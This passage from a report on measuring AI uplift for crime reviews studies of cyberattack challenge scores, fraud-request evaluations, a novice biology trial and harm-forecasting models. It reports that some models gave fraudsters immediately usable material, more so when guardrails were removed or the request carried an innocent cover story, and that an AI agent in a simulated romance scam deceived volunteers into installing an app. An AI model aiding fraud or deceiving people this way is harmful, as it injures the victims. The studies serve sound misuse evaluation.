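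Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only 6 per cent of the time at exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. These scores are now out of date because newer models are far better at exploiting flaws. The team's method for choosing tasks is still useful because it starts from attackers' bottlenecks. The framework also calls for comparing how fast AI, people and other tools work, but the published scores are solve rates, which don't show how much time or money an attacker would save.

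Fraud is harder to score because there is no hidden text to find. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts at the UK's AI Security Institute to script conversations about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Each conversation contained 12 requests covering six stages, from planning a fraud to expanding it. The team put the requests to 14 models and used another model to grade the 20,088 results from 1 to 6.

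For practical usefulness, 88.5 per cent of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, meaning a fraudster could use the material immediately, but the share was 22.5 per cent for models retrained to remove their guardrails. Models also gave more help when the request came with an innocent explanation.

These percentages could make the models look safer than they are, because an offender who gets a useless answer can ask again. If every response had an independent 5.6 per cent chance of being usable, 20 tries would produce at least one usable response 68 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. The study also covered only text, although much AI-related fraud uses images, audio or video. It relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would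 find, rather than testing people with a search engine on the same tasks.

### Testing people with and without AI

A more direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people and withhold it from others. The largest public laboratory trial of this kind concerned biology that could be misused, rather than ordinary crime. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance.

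Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. It made their answers about four times as accurate in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), according to a table of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The two results are compatible because the tasks differed, but anyone who had seen only the computer-based result would probably have expected too much of AI in the laboratory.

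Hong and colleagues also found that, over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. If offenders misjudge AI in the same way, many will try a tool and then give it up.

For fraud, the most relevant comparison may be with the human labour that AI could replace. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 per cent and the human 18 per cent.

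That is about ten people against four. The partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners had six hours of training, far less than a working scammer has. The trial is reasonable evidence that an AI agent can win people's trust over a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than professional scammers.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds, many of them forced to work there by traffickers. The team later added questions about AI, and all 34 people interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. In one compound business, 87 per cent of staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, which is mostly scripted chat that AI could take over. But insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI, and that gangs left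 the final step of extracting large sums to their most skilled people. A trial that measured only how well AI persuades people would have missed both of these obstacles to automation.

### Joining test scores to estimates of harm

Risk models try to turn test scores into estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them for different kinds of cyberattack, in a project led by the organisation SaferAI. Each uses the same basic equation:

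annual harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × harm per success

One model covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues estimated that 10 groups would each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per successful attack. Multiplying these estimates gives about $102 million of harm a year.

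The team then had to estimate how AI would change each number. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had noted that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats, so the estimates had to come from people's judgement. For the ransomware model, nine security experts estimated what would happen if AI could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Asking experts about all nine models would have taken too long, so the team used a language model in place of the experts for the full set.

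The best AI of October 2025 increased annual harm in seven of the nine scenarios, according to the language model's estimates. For ransomware against small companies, where the two sets of estimates could be compared, the human experts expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They left out guardrails and improvements in defence, which probably makes the estimates too high, and didn't model extreme losses separately, which could make them too low.

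The number of offenders is one of the least certain parts of the ransomware model. The most likely number of groups rose only from 10 to 12 with AI, but the range was 4 to 58. The language model based this estimate on how well AI could find and exploit software flaws, which is weak evidence of how many people will take up ransomware. The record of past uptake is better evidence.

The models also assume that every offender in a scenario makes full use of AI. An uptake forecast can correct for this:

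added harm now = share of offenders using AI × added harm if all of them used it

Suppose AI would add $100 million a year in harm if every offender used it. If 20 per cent use it, a first estimate of the added harm is $20 million a year. The true figure could be higher, because the first groups to adopt AI may be the ones that attack most often.

The ransomware model is weakest at the payment step. Before AI, about 30 per cent of victims who reached this step were expected to pay, and the language model's estimates stayed close to that figure even for much more capable AI. But neither benchmark tests negotiation. Murray and colleagues used the one with cryptography tasks because they thought better encryption might put more pressure on victims.

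### What past uptake changes about the tests

Evaluators should compare a model with whatever offenders would otherwise use, to measure marginal risk, the harm the model adds. A benchmark would have shown that CAPTCHA-solving software worked, but not that spammers could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs better for less. For fraud, the comparison should include ready-made scripts, phishing kits and cheap or forced labour as well as search engines.

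Marginal risk can also mislead if evaluators compare each new model only with the one before. Five releases that each increase harm by 20 per cent will together increase it by about 150 per cent, although no single release looks alarming. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools offenders had before AI, as Murray and colleagues do.

Many trials recruit only novices, but forum evidence suggests that experienced offenders have gained more from AI so far. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that AI errors were more common for participants with little or no AI expertise (42 per cent) than for experts (17 per cent). Participants who knew little about hacking also tended to keep pursuing solutions that couldn't work. Mai and colleagues found that models gave similar answers whether a request seemed to come from a beginner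 or a skilled group. But tests with fixed requests don't measure who would notice a mistake in the answer, so skilled users may still benefit more. Novices still need testing, especially with products that do the whole job for them, as booters did.

The most useful tests would cover the steps that limit how much crime offenders can commit. Hughes and colleagues name administration, cashing out and managing customers as barriers to growth for many cybercrime businesses. These steps are harder to test than hacking because they depend on how other people respond. An evaluator could build a mock payment system with realistic fraud checks, or hire people to play suspicious customers. Such tests would cost more than an automatic benchmark, but a model that passed them would be more worrying than one that could write better emails.

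Evaluators also need to repeat their tests, and an uptake forecast can help them decide when. While few offenders use a tool, misjudging its uplift makes little difference to total harm. Once uptake starts to rise steeply, the same mistake affects many more crimes, so frequent testing is most valuable then. The AI Security Institute plans to test several kinds of media and analyse usage data as part of its work on whether criminal misuse has reached a turning point. Evaluators could use such data to see which tasks offenders now attempt and replace tests that no longer match those tasks.

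### From a test result to a loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 fraudsters adopt an AI tool. Before they had it, each made 100 attempts a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, and each success cost a victim $1,000. The tool doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5 per cent, and an evaluation measures both effects correctly.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a limit on collection |
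|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per fraudster | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Victims deceived | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Victims who lose money | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Total loss | $2 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Added loss | None | $4 million | $1 million |

The limit on collection, which could be a shortage of bank accounts or launderers, cuts the added loss by three-quarters, even though the tool performs as well as it did in the test.

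The number of adopters matters just as much. If 200 fraudsters have adopted the tool by the end of the first year, the added loss is running at $400,000 a year, even without a limit on collection, and it rises to $16 million a year if 8,000 eventually adopt it. Measuring the tool's success rate more precisely doesn't reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about whether there will be 200 adopters or 8,000.

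This calculation assumes that all the adopters were already committing fraud. Newcomers have to be counted separately, because without the tool they would have taken nothing. If the tool attracts 500 beginners who each make 100 attempts and succeed 0.5 per cent of the time, they add 250 victims and $250,000 in losses. But if they have to use the same overstretched launderers as everyone else, their fraud may only displace that of other fraudsters, without raising the total.

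### When one offender is enough

Uptake estimates are much less useful for rare attacks that could kill many thousands of people, because a single adopter may be enough. Suppose 10,000 people try to carry out such an attack with AI's help, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A forecaster who looked only at the average success rate would see a figure close to zero. The number of people who try could also be far too small to show up on a diffusion curve for offenders in general.

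A record without any such attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 1.5 per cent a year, there would be a 47 per cent chance of no attacks in 50 years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method, which multiplies the number of offenders before AI by the uplift. For a kind of attack that has never happened, that number is zero, so the estimate is zero however large the uplift.

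Extreme losses also occur in ordinary crime. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 equalled about 30 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI for 2025. A forecast based on typical thefts would have missed most of that harm.

One reply is that a lone attacker still faces bottlenecks. The biology trial supports this because access to AI did not noticeably increase the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. But the trial lasted eight weeks and tested mid-2025 models on fairly ordinary novices. Someone planning a catastrophic attack could have more skill, more time and a better model, and the trial can't show what the most capable person in 10,000 would achieve.

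Another reply is that forecasters can use evaluations even when there is no useful base rate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute consulted 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Taken literally, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. These estimates are opinions, and such epidemics are too rare to check them against, but they show why even a small change in probability could justify strict precautions.

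The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to forecast the result of the biology trial, so it could check those predictions. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They presumably expected other obstacles to prevent much of the added risk.

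Low expected uptake is a reasonable argument for relaxing controls on a tool for petty fraud, but a poor one for relaxing controls on help with mass-casualty attacks. For those attacks, evaluators have to focus on whether a capable, determined person could complete every step and whether the safeguards would stop them. The historical record can still help evaluators identify the steps where earlier attempts failed and estimate how soon a capability that one developer restricts will become available elsewhere.
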